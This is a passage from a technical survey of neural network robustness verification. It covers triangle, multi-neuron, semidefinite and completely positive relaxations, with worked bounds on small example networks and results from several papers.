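They then computed the optimum on real networks. They solved two linear programmes for every hidden neuron, one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit, and then one for each wrong class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. The table gives some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is 100% minus the true robust accuracy. The ranges come from a mixed-integer solver that ran out of time on some images.

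| Training | ε | Robust error, from the mixed-integer solver | Upper bound from the triangle optimum | Upper bound from propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

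Solving the relaxation optimally removes between 35% and 40% of the excess in the propagation bound for the ordinarily trained network, and between 18% and 26% for the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1. A verifier can't remove the rest by solving the same relaxation better. The optimum comes close to the true error only for the networks from certified training, which minimises the propagation bound itself.

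Salman and colleagues also looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, using ten images from each dataset. On the MNIST networks from ordinary and adversarial training, the smallest that PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the size that the relaxations could certify. On CIFAR-10, the factor was between 1.5 and 2 for every kind of training. A weak attack would also inflate these factors, but PGD's weakness probably accounts for only a small part of them, since it found 13.39% robust error on the certified MNIST network at ε = 0.1, where the true figure is 14.45%.

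The paper suggests several causes. The limits l and u are computed as if each neuron in a layer could vary independently, errors in early limits make later limits worse, and each unstable neuron adds its own error. Splitting unstable neurons removes this last error one neuron at a time.

### Relaxing a neuron over all of its inputs

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues replied that the barrier comes from describing a neuron by the single number z. Their relaxation instead treats each of the neuron's inputs as a separate variable with its own limits, and takes the convex hull (the smallest convex region containing all possible values) of the inputs and output together.

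Network A shows what this gains. The triangle lets the first neuron output 1.5 at z1 = 1 because a mixture of z1 = 2, with weight ¾, and z1 = −2, with weight ¼, has an average input of 1 and an average output of 1.5. But z1 is 2 only at the input (1, 1) and −2 only at (−1, −1). Mixing these two inputs with the same weights gives (0.5, 0.5), and the programme was supposed to be describing (1, 0). A relaxation that keeps x1 and x2 separate excludes this mixture. For the first neuron, the formula of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues gives

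y1 ≤ x1 + 1 and y1 ≤ x2 + 1,

whereas the triangle's chord is only the average of the two. For the second neuron, it gives y2 ≤ x1 + 1 and y2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding y1 ≤ 1 + x2 to y2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives F ≤ 2, so the bound is now exact, although the verifier still relaxes each neuron separately.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the new relaxation's advantage over the triangle at a single point can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, n. For example, suppose a neuron adds n inputs from [−1, 1], and half of them are 1 and half are −1. The sum is 0 and the neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows an output of n/2. The new relaxation allows only the true output, because this input is a corner of the box and no mixture of other points in the box equals a corner.

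A neuron with 100 inputs may need up to about 5 × 10³⁰ of these inequalities, but a verifier doesn't have to list them. Given a candidate solution, it can find the most violated inequality, or establish that none is violated, in time proportional to the number of inputs. A simple version of the method sorts the inputs by how far each has moved from the end of its range that makes z smallest, and gets the inequality from the sorted list. The paper presents two verifiers that use this method. OptC2V solves linear programmes and adds inequalities as needed, while FastC2V uses the inequalities within bound propagation. In the experiments, FastC2V certified more images than the best possible verifier that uses only triangles.

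This relaxation is the tightest possible for one neuron whose inputs can take every combination of values in a box. In a deeper layer, the inputs are outputs of earlier neurons and can't take every combination in their box, so error can still build up. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem.

### Functions that some network makes exact

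Different networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may be exact on one and loose on another. For example, |x| equals both ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2·ReLU(x) − x. On [−1, 1], bound propagation with the lower line y ≥ 0 gives a minimum of 0 for the first network, which is correct, and −1 for the second. The triangle relaxation gives 0 for both.

Baader and colleagues therefore asked which functions can be represented by a network that a given relaxation analyses exactly. They consider continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. A single finite network must represent the function, and the relaxation must give the function's exact minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. The known answers for functions of one variable are as follows.

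| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | Yes | No | No |
| CROWN or DeepPoly, with α fixed at 0 or at 1 | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| All neurons of a layer jointly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Interval arithmetic fails on |x|, for example. It gives ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) an upper bound of 2 on [−1, 1], where the maximum is 1. Earlier work showed that no other network for |x| passes the test either. Interval arithmetic succeeds on monotone functions because a network can build them out of steps. Each step rises from 0 to some height β and uses two ReLUs in sequence, one to cut off values below 0 and one to cut off values above β. All the steps rise in the same direction, so they reach their highest values at the same end of the input interval, and adding their ranges gives the exact range of their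 sum.

For convex functions, Baader and colleagues use one hidden layer that adds a ReLU with a positive weight at each point where the slope changes. On an interval, the upper edge of each ReLU's triangle relaxation is the chord between the endpoints. These chords add up to the chord of the whole function, so the triangle bound is exact. Each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, so the number of possible networks is exponential in the number of bends. The triangle relaxation is exact on all of them, while the relaxation with α fixed at 0 is exact on only one.

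With two inputs, this argument fails because different neurons can reach their extremes at different corners of the box, as the two neurons of Network A do.

Baader and colleagues prove that choosing a better network can't always solve the problem. Even for a function as simple as max(x1, x2), every finite ReLU network that computes it has some box on which the triangle relaxation is not exact.

1. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces. Somewhere on the line x1 = x2 there is therefore a point with a small box around it in which every neuron either never switches or switches exactly on that line.
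2. Within this box, the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) computes the same function, and its triangle bounds are at least as tight as those of the original network.
3. After shifting and rescaling, the box contains [0, 1]². There the chord gives x2 + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1.

The result also rules out every relaxation looser than the triangle. It is striking because max(x1, x2) is monotone, so its exact maximum on a box is its value at the upper corner.

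The impossibility theorem concerns exactness on all boxes, and the error it guarantees can be small. For x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) on a square centred on the line x1 = x2, the gap is half the side of the square, so it shrinks with ε. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem that any continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network on which even interval bounds are correct to within any chosen error, though the known constructions need wider networks for smaller errors. Because certification needs only the correct sign of φ*, the impossibility theorem doesn't show that a robust classifier cannot be certified with the triangle relaxation.

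The theorem does not cover the relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, which uses the smallest convex region containing the inputs x1 and x2 together with the output ReLU(x1 − x2). Adding x2 to this output gives max(x1, x2), and because x2 is linear, the relaxation stays as tight and the bounds on max(x1, x2) are exact on every box. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call their method a single-neuron relaxation, but Baader and colleagues classify it as multi-neuron because it considers several inputs together.

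### Relaxing whole layers at once

Multi-neuron relaxations can go much further than this. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, study the strongest one possible for a single layer, which takes the convex hull of all the layer's inputs and outputs together. They prove that it is still incomplete for general ReLU networks. Their example has inputs in [−1, 1] and two neurons in its first hidden layer:

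h1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5), h2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

The later layers compute f = |h1 − 1| + |h2 − 1|. The true minimum of f is 1. If either neuron is off, its term equals 1, so f is at least 1. If both are on, then h1 + h2 = −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1, so f is again at least 1.

The input (−1, −1) gives (h1, h2) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex region that contains both of these points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), which the network never reaches. A layer-by-layer relaxation passes this region to the later layers, whose constraints can't remove the midpoint. Since f is 0 there, the lower bound on f is at most 0. The true maximum of φ = −f is −1, so the property holds, but no layer-by-layer convex relaxation can certify it. Multiplying the output weights by a large enough constant makes the error arbitrarily large.

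Treating several adjacent layers together doesn't remove the limit. Mao and colleagues separate the first and second parts of the network with layers that pass their inputs on unchanged. With enough of these layers, no block covers both parts, even if a block may include 99% of the network's layers. Only a relaxation that takes the convex hull of the entire network at once is always exact, and computing that hull is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues extend the result to other activation functions such as tanh, and argue that the "single-neuron" barrier should be renamed the universal convex barrier.

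The same paper also proves that for any ReLU network f and any convex polytope of inputs (a region with flat sides, such as a box), there is another network that equals f on that region and whose exact minimum and maximum there are given by the strongest single-layer relaxation. The proof widens the hidden layers with neurons that copy the input forward, so that the last layer has enough information about the input to recover the convex hull of f's whole graph. The later computation has to use these copies. If the example network only carried them alongside h1 and h2, the relaxation would still include the midpoint (1, 1), paired with the input (−1, 0), and the bound would stay at 0.

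Mao and colleagues contrast this theorem with the impossibility result for max(x1, x2), but the two set different standards. Baader and colleagues require one network to be exact on every box, whereas Mao and colleagues fix the input region first and then choose the network. Under the weaker standard, even interval arithmetic can be exact. If m and M are the true minimum and maximum of f on the region, the network

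M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(f − m))

equals f there, and interval arithmetic gives exactly the range from m to M. Writing this network down requires the two numbers that the verifier is trying to find. The practical value of a rewriting theorem therefore depends on how cheaply one can build the new network and bound it. Mao and colleagues say that theirs doesn't directly yield a practical algorithm, and that the relaxation may be intractable on the rewritten network. They see more promise in using multi-neuron relaxations to bound the subproblems of branch and bound.

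### How the error varies with depth and input radius

None of these theorems gives the size of the error on a typical network. Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Relaxation*, study how it depends on depth and on the radius of the input box. They replace every ReLU with its chord, which turns the whole network into one linear function, and measure how far this function's output is from the true output at the same input. (The paper swaps the usual meanings of "sound" and "complete".)

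In theory, this distance grows at least exponentially with depth if every weight, multiplied by the slope of the corresponding chord, is at least 1 in absolute value. This condition is demanding, because a chord's slope is ½ when its limits are symmetric about zero, and the weights would then have to be at least 2 in absolute value. The distance also grew exponentially in an experiment on 30 random networks with between 1 and 30 hidden layers, but their weights lay between −1 and 1, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The distance presumably grew there because each layer adds up the errors of up to 100 neurons. The paper also computes the chords for a box of radius 0.025 but describes drawing its test inputs from a box of radius 1, where the chords are mostly not valid bounds.

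The experiments on input radius used two small trained networks, one with 32 hidden neurons for MNIST and one with 96 for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The average distance grew roughly in proportion to the radius. At radii of 0.5 and above, the linear function gave a different label from the network for almost every sampled input. A radius of 0.5 is five times the ε = 0.1 common in work on MNIST, and at ordinary radii the labels differed much less often.

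The distance at a fixed input differs from the relaxation gap, which compares two maxima that may occur at different inputs. In Network A, the chords give x1 + 2, so at the input (0, 0) the distance from the true output of 0 is 2, while the relaxation gap is 1. If the box has radius r instead of 1, both are r times as large, consistent with the growth that Papamichail and colleagues observed. Tang's earlier analysis covers relaxations whose upper and lower lines are parallel. It bounds the gap between the computed and true limits using the vertical distance between the lines in each layer and the weights of later layers. For a ReLU with lines parallel to its chord, this distance is −u·l/(u − l), so a neuron adds little error if either of its limits is close to zero.

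## The semidefinite relaxation and the exact programme it weakens

The triangle relaxation overestimates the maximum of Network A because it bounds the two neurons separately. Raghunathan and colleagues' semidefinite relaxation links neurons by tracking products, such as the product of two neurons' outputs. It lowers the bound on Network A from 3 to 1 + √2 (about 2.41), which is still above the true maximum of 2. Later work found a convex programme that is always exact, and the semidefinite relaxation is a weakened form of it.

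### From a maximum to a matrix

Here y is a neuron's input and z is its output, the reverse of their roles in the linear programmes above. The derivation has five steps.

1. Replace z = ReLU(y) with three inequalities, z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) ≤ 0. The first two make both factors of the product non-negative, so the third forces the product to be zero. Then z equals either 0 or y, and the first two inequalities pick the larger.
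2. Write the box in the same style. An input between l and u satisfies (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or x² ≤ (l + u)·x − l·u. For the range [−1, 1], this is x² ≤ 1.
3. List the number 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs in a vector v, and collect all their pairwise products in the matrix P = vvᵀ. For Network A, v = (1, x1, x2, z1, z2) and P has five rows and five columns. The first row contains the values themselves, and the rest contains products such as x1·z2.
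4. Rewrite every constraint in terms of the entries of P. Each is now linear, since a product such as x1·z1 is a single entry. The problem is still exact if P must have the form vvᵀ, which means that P is positive semidefinite and has rank one.
5. Drop the demand for rank one.

A matrix is positive semidefinite if its entries are the dot products of some list of vectors. Such matrices form a convex set, so after step 5 the problem is a semidefinite programme, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. Every real input still gives an allowed matrix, so the optimum is a sound upper bound. Zhang attributes all of the problem's non-convexity to the rank condition.

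For a deeper network, the matrix gets a row and a column for every neuron in every layer. Each hidden neuron also gets a box constraint like the one in step 2, with limits from interval arithmetic. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the bounds were nearly useless without these constraints.

Wang, Jha and Dvijotham (2023), in *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification*, treat the derivation as a method for any network and attack that quadratic constraints can describe. An attack limited by Euclidean distance, for example, needs only one constraint, Σ(x_i − a_i)² ≤ ε², where a is the original input. They also point out that a ReLU has more than one exact quadratic description. An alternative description uses a switch s with s(s − 1) = 0, (s − ½)·y ≥ 0 and z = s·y. Descriptions that agree for rank-one matrices can give different bounds once step 5 removes the rank condition.

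### Numbers that become vectors

Because P contains dot products, dropping the rank condition amounts to replacing each number with a vector. The number 1 becomes a vector e of length 1. Each input and neuron output also becomes a vector, and its value is the dot product of that vector with e, which is the vector's coordinate along e. P has rank one when every vector lies on the line through e, and the vectors then behave like ordinary numbers.

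The ReLU constraint z·(z − y) ≤ 0 now describes a ball that has the vector y as a diameter. The linear constraints cut this ball with a plane, and z may lie anywhere in the remaining cap. The largest possible value of z is

(e·y + |y|)/2,

where |y| is the length of the vector. If y lies along e, then |y| is the absolute value of e·y, and the formula gives exactly max(y, 0). If y points partly away from e, its length is greater than its value and z can exceed the ReLU's true output. This explains why the relaxation needs limits on the squares. A constraint on x² limits the length of the vector x, and so how far it can turn away from e while keeping the same value.

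For a triangle graph, the MAX-CUT network adds up the pairwise distances between three inputs in [0, 1], and its true maximum is 2. The semidefinite relaxation lets the inputs be points in a ball of diameter 1, which raises the bound to 3√3/2, or about 2.60, reached when the points form an equilateral triangle. The triangle relaxation of the ReLUs gives a looser bound of 3.

### The bound on Network A

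For Network A, y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, now as vectors. Adding the largest values of z1 and z2 gives

F ≤ e·x1 + (|x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2|)/2.

The first term is at most 1 because x1 has length at most 1. For the second, the parallelogram law gives |x1 + x2|² + |x1 − x2|² = 2|x1|² + 2|x2|², which is at most 4. Two lengths whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most 2√2, so F is at most 1 + √2. The vectors that attain this bound are x1 = e and a unit vector x2 perpendicular to e. They don't lie on one line, so the optimal matrix has rank two.

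The triangle relaxation's value of 3 would need both |y1| and |y2| to equal 2. Each can reach 2 separately, but the parallelogram law prevents them from doing so together.

With threshold t = 2.5, the true maximum of φ = F − t is −0.5. The semidefinite bound is looser, at about −0.09, but it is still negative and so certifies the property. With t = 2.2, the true maximum is −0.2 and the property still holds, but the bound is about +0.21, so the result is inconclusive.

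The semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the triangle relaxation can grow with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a network that adds the outputs of m neurons, each with d inputs from [−1, 1] and weights drawn at random from −1 and +1. The triangle bound is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. A random corner of the box gives an output of about 0.4·m√d, so when m is at least d, the semidefinite bound is within a constant factor of the true maximum, while the triangle bound is too large by a factor that grows like √d.

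For a single neuron, the triangle relaxation is at least as tight as the semidefinite one. If the neuron's input y ranges from −1 to 3, at y = 0 the triangle allows outputs up to 0.75 and the semidefinite relaxation allows outputs up to about 0.87. The semidefinite relaxation is tighter only when several neurons share inputs.

### Constraints that hold only on average

The optimal matrix for Network A resembles an average of products over two runs of the network, at the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). Over these runs, x2 averages 0 but x2² averages 1. If the runs were genuine, F would be 2 in both and the bound would be exact. The matrix instead splits into the following two runs with equal weight.

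| Quantity | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (x1, x2) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Neuron inputs (y1, y2) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| True outputs | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Outputs in the relaxation (z1, z2) | (1.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 1.71) | (1.21, 1.21) |
| Slacks (z1 − y1, z2 − y2) | (−0.29, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.29) | (0.21, 0.21) |
| z1·(z1 − y1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
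| Product of the two slacks | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |

The slack z − y is the amount by which a neuron's output exceeds its input, and for a real ReLU it is never negative. In the first run, the first neuron outputs 1.71 although its input is 2, so its slack is negative. The second neuron outputs 0.71 although its input is 0. Neither run obeys the ReLU, but their averages satisfy every constraint of the semidefinite programme. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, attribute the relaxation gap to the programme imposing constraints on a sum of terms, which individual terms may break.

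### A convex programme that is exact

Brown and colleagues close the gap by requiring the matrix of products to be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of terms wwᵀ in which no vector w has a negative entry. To do this, they describe each neuron by two non-negative numbers, its output z and its slack z − y, at least one of which is always zero. They also add slack variables for the inequalities that define the input region.

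Each term of the sum must then represent an actual run of the network once it is rescaled so that its entry for the constant 1 equals 1.

- The programme imposes every linear equation twice, once on the average of the two sides and once on the average of their squares. If a quantity has average b and its square has average b², its variance is zero, so it equals b in every term. The weights and biases therefore hold in every term.
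- The products of z and its slack must add up to zero. None of them can be negative, so each of them is zero, and every term obeys the ReLU.
- The input slacks are also non-negative in every term, so every term starts from an allowed input.

The value of the programme is then a weighted average of real network outputs, which can't exceed their maximum. Any single run of the network is also an allowed solution, so the optimum equals φ*. Brown and colleagues derive the theorem from an earlier general result by Samuel Burer, which requires bounded variables. The variables are bounded when the input region is.

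This programme is exact for any ReLU network. It is also convex, because the objective and all the equations are linear and the completely positive matrices form a convex set. This is consistent with the hardness results, because a convex problem can still be hard to solve. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) note in *(DNN)²* that even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the shape of the set of completely positive matrices, rather than from the choice of neuron states as in a mixed-integer programme.

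### Non-negative entries

This form of the problem can be relaxed by keeping every equation and enlarging only the set of matrices. Every completely positive matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. Matrices with these two properties are called doubly non-negative, and both properties are easy to impose. For matrices with up to four rows, they also guarantee complete positivity, but verification problems almost always need more rows. The doubly non-negative programme is the first level of a hierarchy of semidefinite programmes that approximate the completely positive one increasingly closely, but the computation they require grows rapidly. The 2018 relaxation is weaker than all of these because it requires only a few products of slacks to be non-negative, such as (x − l)(u − x) for each input, which gives the limit on x².

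On Network A, the new condition rules out the semidefinite optimum, where the product of the two slacks is −0.21. Forbidding negative products among the neurons' outputs and slacks lowers the bound from 2.41 to 4/√3, or about 2.31. The doubly non-negative programme also requires products with the slacks of the box to be non-negative. One of these is (1 + x2)·(z1 − y1), which can't be negative for a real input but is −0.29 at the semidefinite optimum. Requiring all such products to be non-negative lowers the bound to √10 − 1, or about 2.16.

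The programme is therefore not exact on Network A. One solution that reaches 2.16 has x1 = (0.897, −0.441, 0), x2 = (0, 0, 1) and z1, z2 = (1.081, −0.221, ±0.816), where the first coordinate of each vector is its value. All the products are non-negative up to rounding, but no mixture of real runs could produce them, because the average of F over real runs is at most 2.

| Condition on the matrix of products | Bound on F | t = 2.5 | t = 2.2 | t = 2.1 |
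|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely positive | 2 | Certified | Certified | Certified |
| Doubly non-negative | 2.16 | Certified | Certified | Undecided |
| Positive semidefinite, with limits on the squares (2018 relaxation) | 2.41 | Certified | Undecided | Undecided |

### Tests on small random networks

Brown and colleagues compared several relaxations on 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output. They drew the weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, let both inputs range from −1 to 0.1, and found the true minimum output with a mixed-integer solver. The doubly non-negative bound was usually the tightest and often exact. The semidefinite relaxation by Fazlyab and co-authors was exact on some networks, as was the one by Batten and co-authors (2021), which adds the triangle's upper edge to the 2018 relaxation. The 2018 relaxation was never exact.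 Each of these three relaxations had a median gap orders of magnitude larger than that of the doubly non-negative programme.

They also removed constraints from the doubly non-negative programme one group at a time. The relative error ranged from 243 to about 51,000 without the requirement that products be non-negative, and from 63 to about 40,000 without the squared versions of the network's equations. Dropping the plain linear constraints on the input increased the error least, and the bound sometimes stayed exact. The published relaxations also lack some of these constraints, but their errors were much smaller because they add others, such as upper limits on each neuron's output.

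The comparison may overstate how loose the 2018 relaxation is, because the experiments may have used a weaker form of it. Brown and colleagues list the squared network equations among the constraints it omits, but whether it omits them depends on how one writes the programme. Raghunathan and colleagues substitute the weighted sum of inputs for y, so the equation holds automatically in every term. Brown and colleagues rewrite the programme with a separate row for each slack and impose only the unsquared equation. They call the two forms equivalent, which is true for rank-one matrices but not after the relaxation. On Network A the rewritten form gives a bound of 4, the same as interval arithmetic, while the original gives 2.41.

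### What the rank of a solution shows

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) write in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* that a semidefinite relaxation is exact if and only if it has a rank-one solution. Brown and colleagues write that rank one is sufficient for exactness but not necessary. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns whether a rank-one solution exists, while the second concerns the solution the solver returns. If the bound is exact, a true worst-case input gives a rank-one matrix that attains it, so a rank-one optimal solution exists, but the solver may return another optimal matrix with a higher rank.

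Brown and colleagues construct a network on which this happens. It has three hidden layers and computes −(|x1| + |x2|) on the square [−1, 1]², so its minimum is −2, reached at all four corners. For the doubly non-negative programme, their solver returned a matrix of rank four and a value of −2.0002, which matches the minimum up to numerical error. They split the matrix into four terms with non-negative entries, one for each corner, which showed that the solver had found a mixture of all the worst inputs.

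A rank-one solution proves that the bound is exact because it gives an input that attains the bound. A completely positive solution also proves this once its non-negative terms are found, since each term describes an actual run of the network that attains the bound. Brown and colleagues suggest searching for these terms as a routine check, but the search is hard in general, and the bound may still be exact if it fails. Zhang's stricter definition requires the rank-one solution to be unique, which avoids the search but excludes every problem with tied worst inputs, such as this one. Sufficient conditions on the network and the input region can show that a rank-one solution exists without solving the programme.

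### A solver for the doubly non-negative programme

Requiring the products to be non-negative adds an inequality for nearly every entry in the matrix, and the number of entries grows with the square of the number of neurons. Interior-point methods, the standard solvers for semidefinite programmes, soon run out of memory.

The solver (DNN)², from August 2026, avoids storing the full matrix by using Burer–Monteiro factorisation, which works directly with the vectors whose dot products form the matrix. The matrix is therefore positive semidefinite by construction. Zhang and colleagues restrict each variable's vector to two dimensions, so a problem with n variables has 2n unknowns instead of about n²/2.

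However, the restricted problem is no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum, just as PGD may stop at a local peak. When the verifier maximises φ, a local optimum can lie below the relaxation's true maximum, and possibly below φ*. It is therefore unsound to use it as an upper bound without a separate proof that no other allowed matrix gives a higher value.

The proof gives each constraint a multiplier that penalises violations. The multipliers and the objective define a certificate matrix S. If the multipliers satisfy the usual optimality conditions and S has no negative eigenvalue, the solution is optimal among all doubly non-negative matrices, including those that need more than two dimensions. For the 2018 relaxation, the multipliers are unique under a mild condition, so one check of S is conclusive. In the doubly non-negative programme, many products are usually zero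 at once, so many sets of multipliers fit the same solution. The set that the solver returns may fail the test even when another would pass.

Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the valid multipliers that maximise the smallest eigenvalue of S. If the maximum reaches zero, the solution is optimal. If it is negative, the solution is not optimal, provided the programme satisfies a standard regularity condition. In floating-point arithmetic, the optimality conditions hold only approximately, so the search allows small errors in them.

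They tested the method on the kind of network Brown and colleagues used, with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. (DNN)² found the exact minimum in 95% of queries, and the certificate confirmed optimality each time. They then varied the width of a single hidden layer and, separately, the number of four-neuron hidden layers, with 100 random networks of each size. The doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances, judged against a mixed-integer solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The two-dimensional version reached the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of queries, depending on network size.

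The certificate never confirmed a solution that wasn't optimal. In 0.075% of queries, the bound matched the exact value but the search for multipliers ran out of time. A successful search proves only that the solver has found the best value of the relaxation. Zhang and colleagues needed the mixed-integer solver to establish that this value was exact.

The speed results cover only the first half of the procedure and leave out the search for a certificate. Zhang and colleagues still run that search as a semidefinite programme of the same size as the one they set out to avoid. They suggest that a search needing less computation would do, since any suitable multipliers complete the proof. They timed the solver on networks with k hidden layers of k neurons, all weights equal to 1 and a single allowed input. The interior-point method ran out of memory at k = 11. (DNN)² was slower on small networks,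 but its running time increased much less with k. With a single allowed input there are no other inputs to search over, so these times are little guide to speed on difficult queries.

A network with ten hidden neurons has at most 1,024 on/off patterns, which a complete verifier can check quickly. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the doubly non-negative relaxation remains exact on larger, trained networks. It can be inexact with only two neurons, as in Network A, though that network's weights may be unusual. The network's output reaches its maximum along a whole edge of the box, and a neuron is about to switch off at one end of that edge. Random weights almost never produce such a tie.

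## A sufficient condition for exactness based on local linearity

Solving the semidefinite relaxation gives an upper bound on φ*, but the bound's value alone doesn't show whether it is exact. Dvijotham and colleagues found a condition that guarantees exactness. It applies to an input x* where φ has a local maximum, such as one PGD found. If every neuron is far enough from switching on or off at x*, and φ is steep enough there, then x* is the worst input in the whole box and the relaxation's bound equals φ(x*).

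They call this the first known sufficient condition for exact verification in polynomial time, although several of the same authors had already proved a similar result for smooth activations such as tanh. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) considers networks with one hidden layer and attacks bounded in Euclidean distance. It shows that a simple iteration finds the worst input if the attack radius is below ν/(2L), where ν measures the steepness of φ at the original input and L bounds how fast the gradient of φ can change. The slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, so it has no finite L. The later theorem instead uses each neuron's distance from the jump.

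### Turning constraints into penalties

Take a network with one hidden layer. Let v = Wx + b be the neurons' inputs, h = ReLU(v) their outputs and φ = c·h the violation, where c_j is the weight of neuron j in φ. Each input x_i ranges over an interval with centre x̄_i and half-width ε_i.

Dvijotham and colleagues start from the quadratic description of the ReLU behind the semidefinite relaxation, h_j·(v_j − h_j) = 0 with h_j ≥ v_j and h_j ≥ 0. They then let x and h vary independently and add a term to φ for each constraint. The result is called a Lagrangian:

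L(x, h) = c·h + Σ λ_j·h_j·(v_j − h_j) + Σ μ_j·(h_j − v_j) + Σ μ′_j·h_j + Σ ν_i·(ε_i² − (x_i − x̄_i)²).

Another term, with multipliers ρ_j, handles the limits on each h_j in the same way that the last term handles the limits on the inputs. The multipliers λ_j can have either sign, but the others can't be negative. In a real run of the network, the λ terms are zero and the remaining terms are zero or positive, so L is at least φ. The maximum of L over x and h is therefore an upper bound on φ* for any allowed multipliers, and the verifier searches for the multipliers that minimize this bound.

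Maximising L can be hard because a quadratic function may have several local maxima on a box. The relaxation therefore allows only multipliers that make L concave, so that every local maximum is global. L is concave exactly when a block matrix is positive semidefinite. The matrix has diagonal blocks 2·diag(λ + ρ) and 2·diag(ν), and off-diagonal blocks −diag(λ)·W and its transpose. With this restriction, finding the best multipliers is a semidefinite programme.

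### Margins of linearity and Theorem 1

An input is a locally linear point if φ equals a linear function plus a constant in some neighborhood of it. This holds whenever no neuron's input is exactly zero, so almost every input to a ReLU network qualifies. The theorem therefore also depends on how far each neuron is from switching at that input, given by the margins of linearity s_j = |v_j|.

Theorem 1 says that a locally linear local maximum x* is a global maximum, and that the relaxation is exact, if the matrix

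diag(|g_i|/ε_i) − Wᵀ·diag(max(c_j, 0)/(2·s_j))·W

is positive semidefinite. The symbols are as follows.

- g_i is the derivative of φ with respect to input i at x*, and ε_i is the half-width of that input's range.
- W is the matrix of first-layer weights.
- c_j is the weight of neuron j in φ. Only positive weights count, and they count whether the neuron is on or off.
- s_j is the margin of neuron j at x*.

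The proof constructs multipliers that make the bound equal to φ(x*).

1. At a local maximum, every input with a non-zero derivative is at one end of its range, since otherwise a small step would raise φ.
2. Set λ_j = max(c_j, 0)/s_j and ν_i = |g_i|/(2·ε_i). For a neuron with negative c_j, give the multiplier −c_j to the constraint h_j ≥ v_j if the neuron is on, or to h_j ≥ 0 if it is off. All the added terms then vanish at x*, so L equals φ(x*) there.
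3. With these multipliers, every derivative of L is zero at x* and its neuron outputs.
4. If the matrix in the theorem is positive semidefinite, L is concave, so this point is the maximum of L. The upper bound is then φ(x*), which can't exceed φ*, so all three are equal.

(Dvijotham and colleagues use slightly larger values of λ and take a limit, which avoids dividing by zero.)

With these multipliers, eliminating h from L turns each ReLU with a positive weight into the parabola (v_j + s_j)²/(4·s_j), which touches the ReLU at v_j = ±s_j and lies above it everywhere else. The parabola's upward curvature is 1/(2·s_j), so a wider margin gives a flatter parabola. The terms for the box have downward curvature |g_i|/ε_i in the direction of input i. The matrix in the theorem is the downward curvature minus the upward curvature, and if it is positive semidefinite, the total has no peak other than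 x*.

### A network that passes the test

Two small changes to Network A make the condition hold. Call the result Network B:

F(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) + 0.5·ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1), with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1].

Both neurons' inputs range from −1 to 3, so both are unstable. Interval arithmetic bounds F above by 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. The triangle relaxation gives the upper bound 1.125·x1 + 0.375·x2 + 2.25, whose maximum is 3.75.

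At the corner (1, 1), the neurons' inputs are 3 and 1, which are also their margins, and F is 3.5. Both neurons are on, and the gradient is (1.5, 0.5). Both components are positive and both coordinates are at the top of their ranges, so the corner is a local maximum. The terms max(c_j, 0)/(2·s_j) are 1/6 and 1/4, and the test matrix has 13/12 and 1/12 on its diagonal and 1/12 off it. Its determinant is 1/12, so it is positive definite, and the relaxation gives exactly 3.5.

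Replacing the two ReLUs with their parabolas and adding the terms for the box turns this into a proof that fits on two lines:

F ≤ (x1 + x2 + 4)²/12 + (x1 − x2 + 2)²/8 + ¾·(1 − x1²) + ¼·(1 − x2²)

= 3.5 − (x1 − 1)²/2 − (x1 + x2 − 2)²/24.

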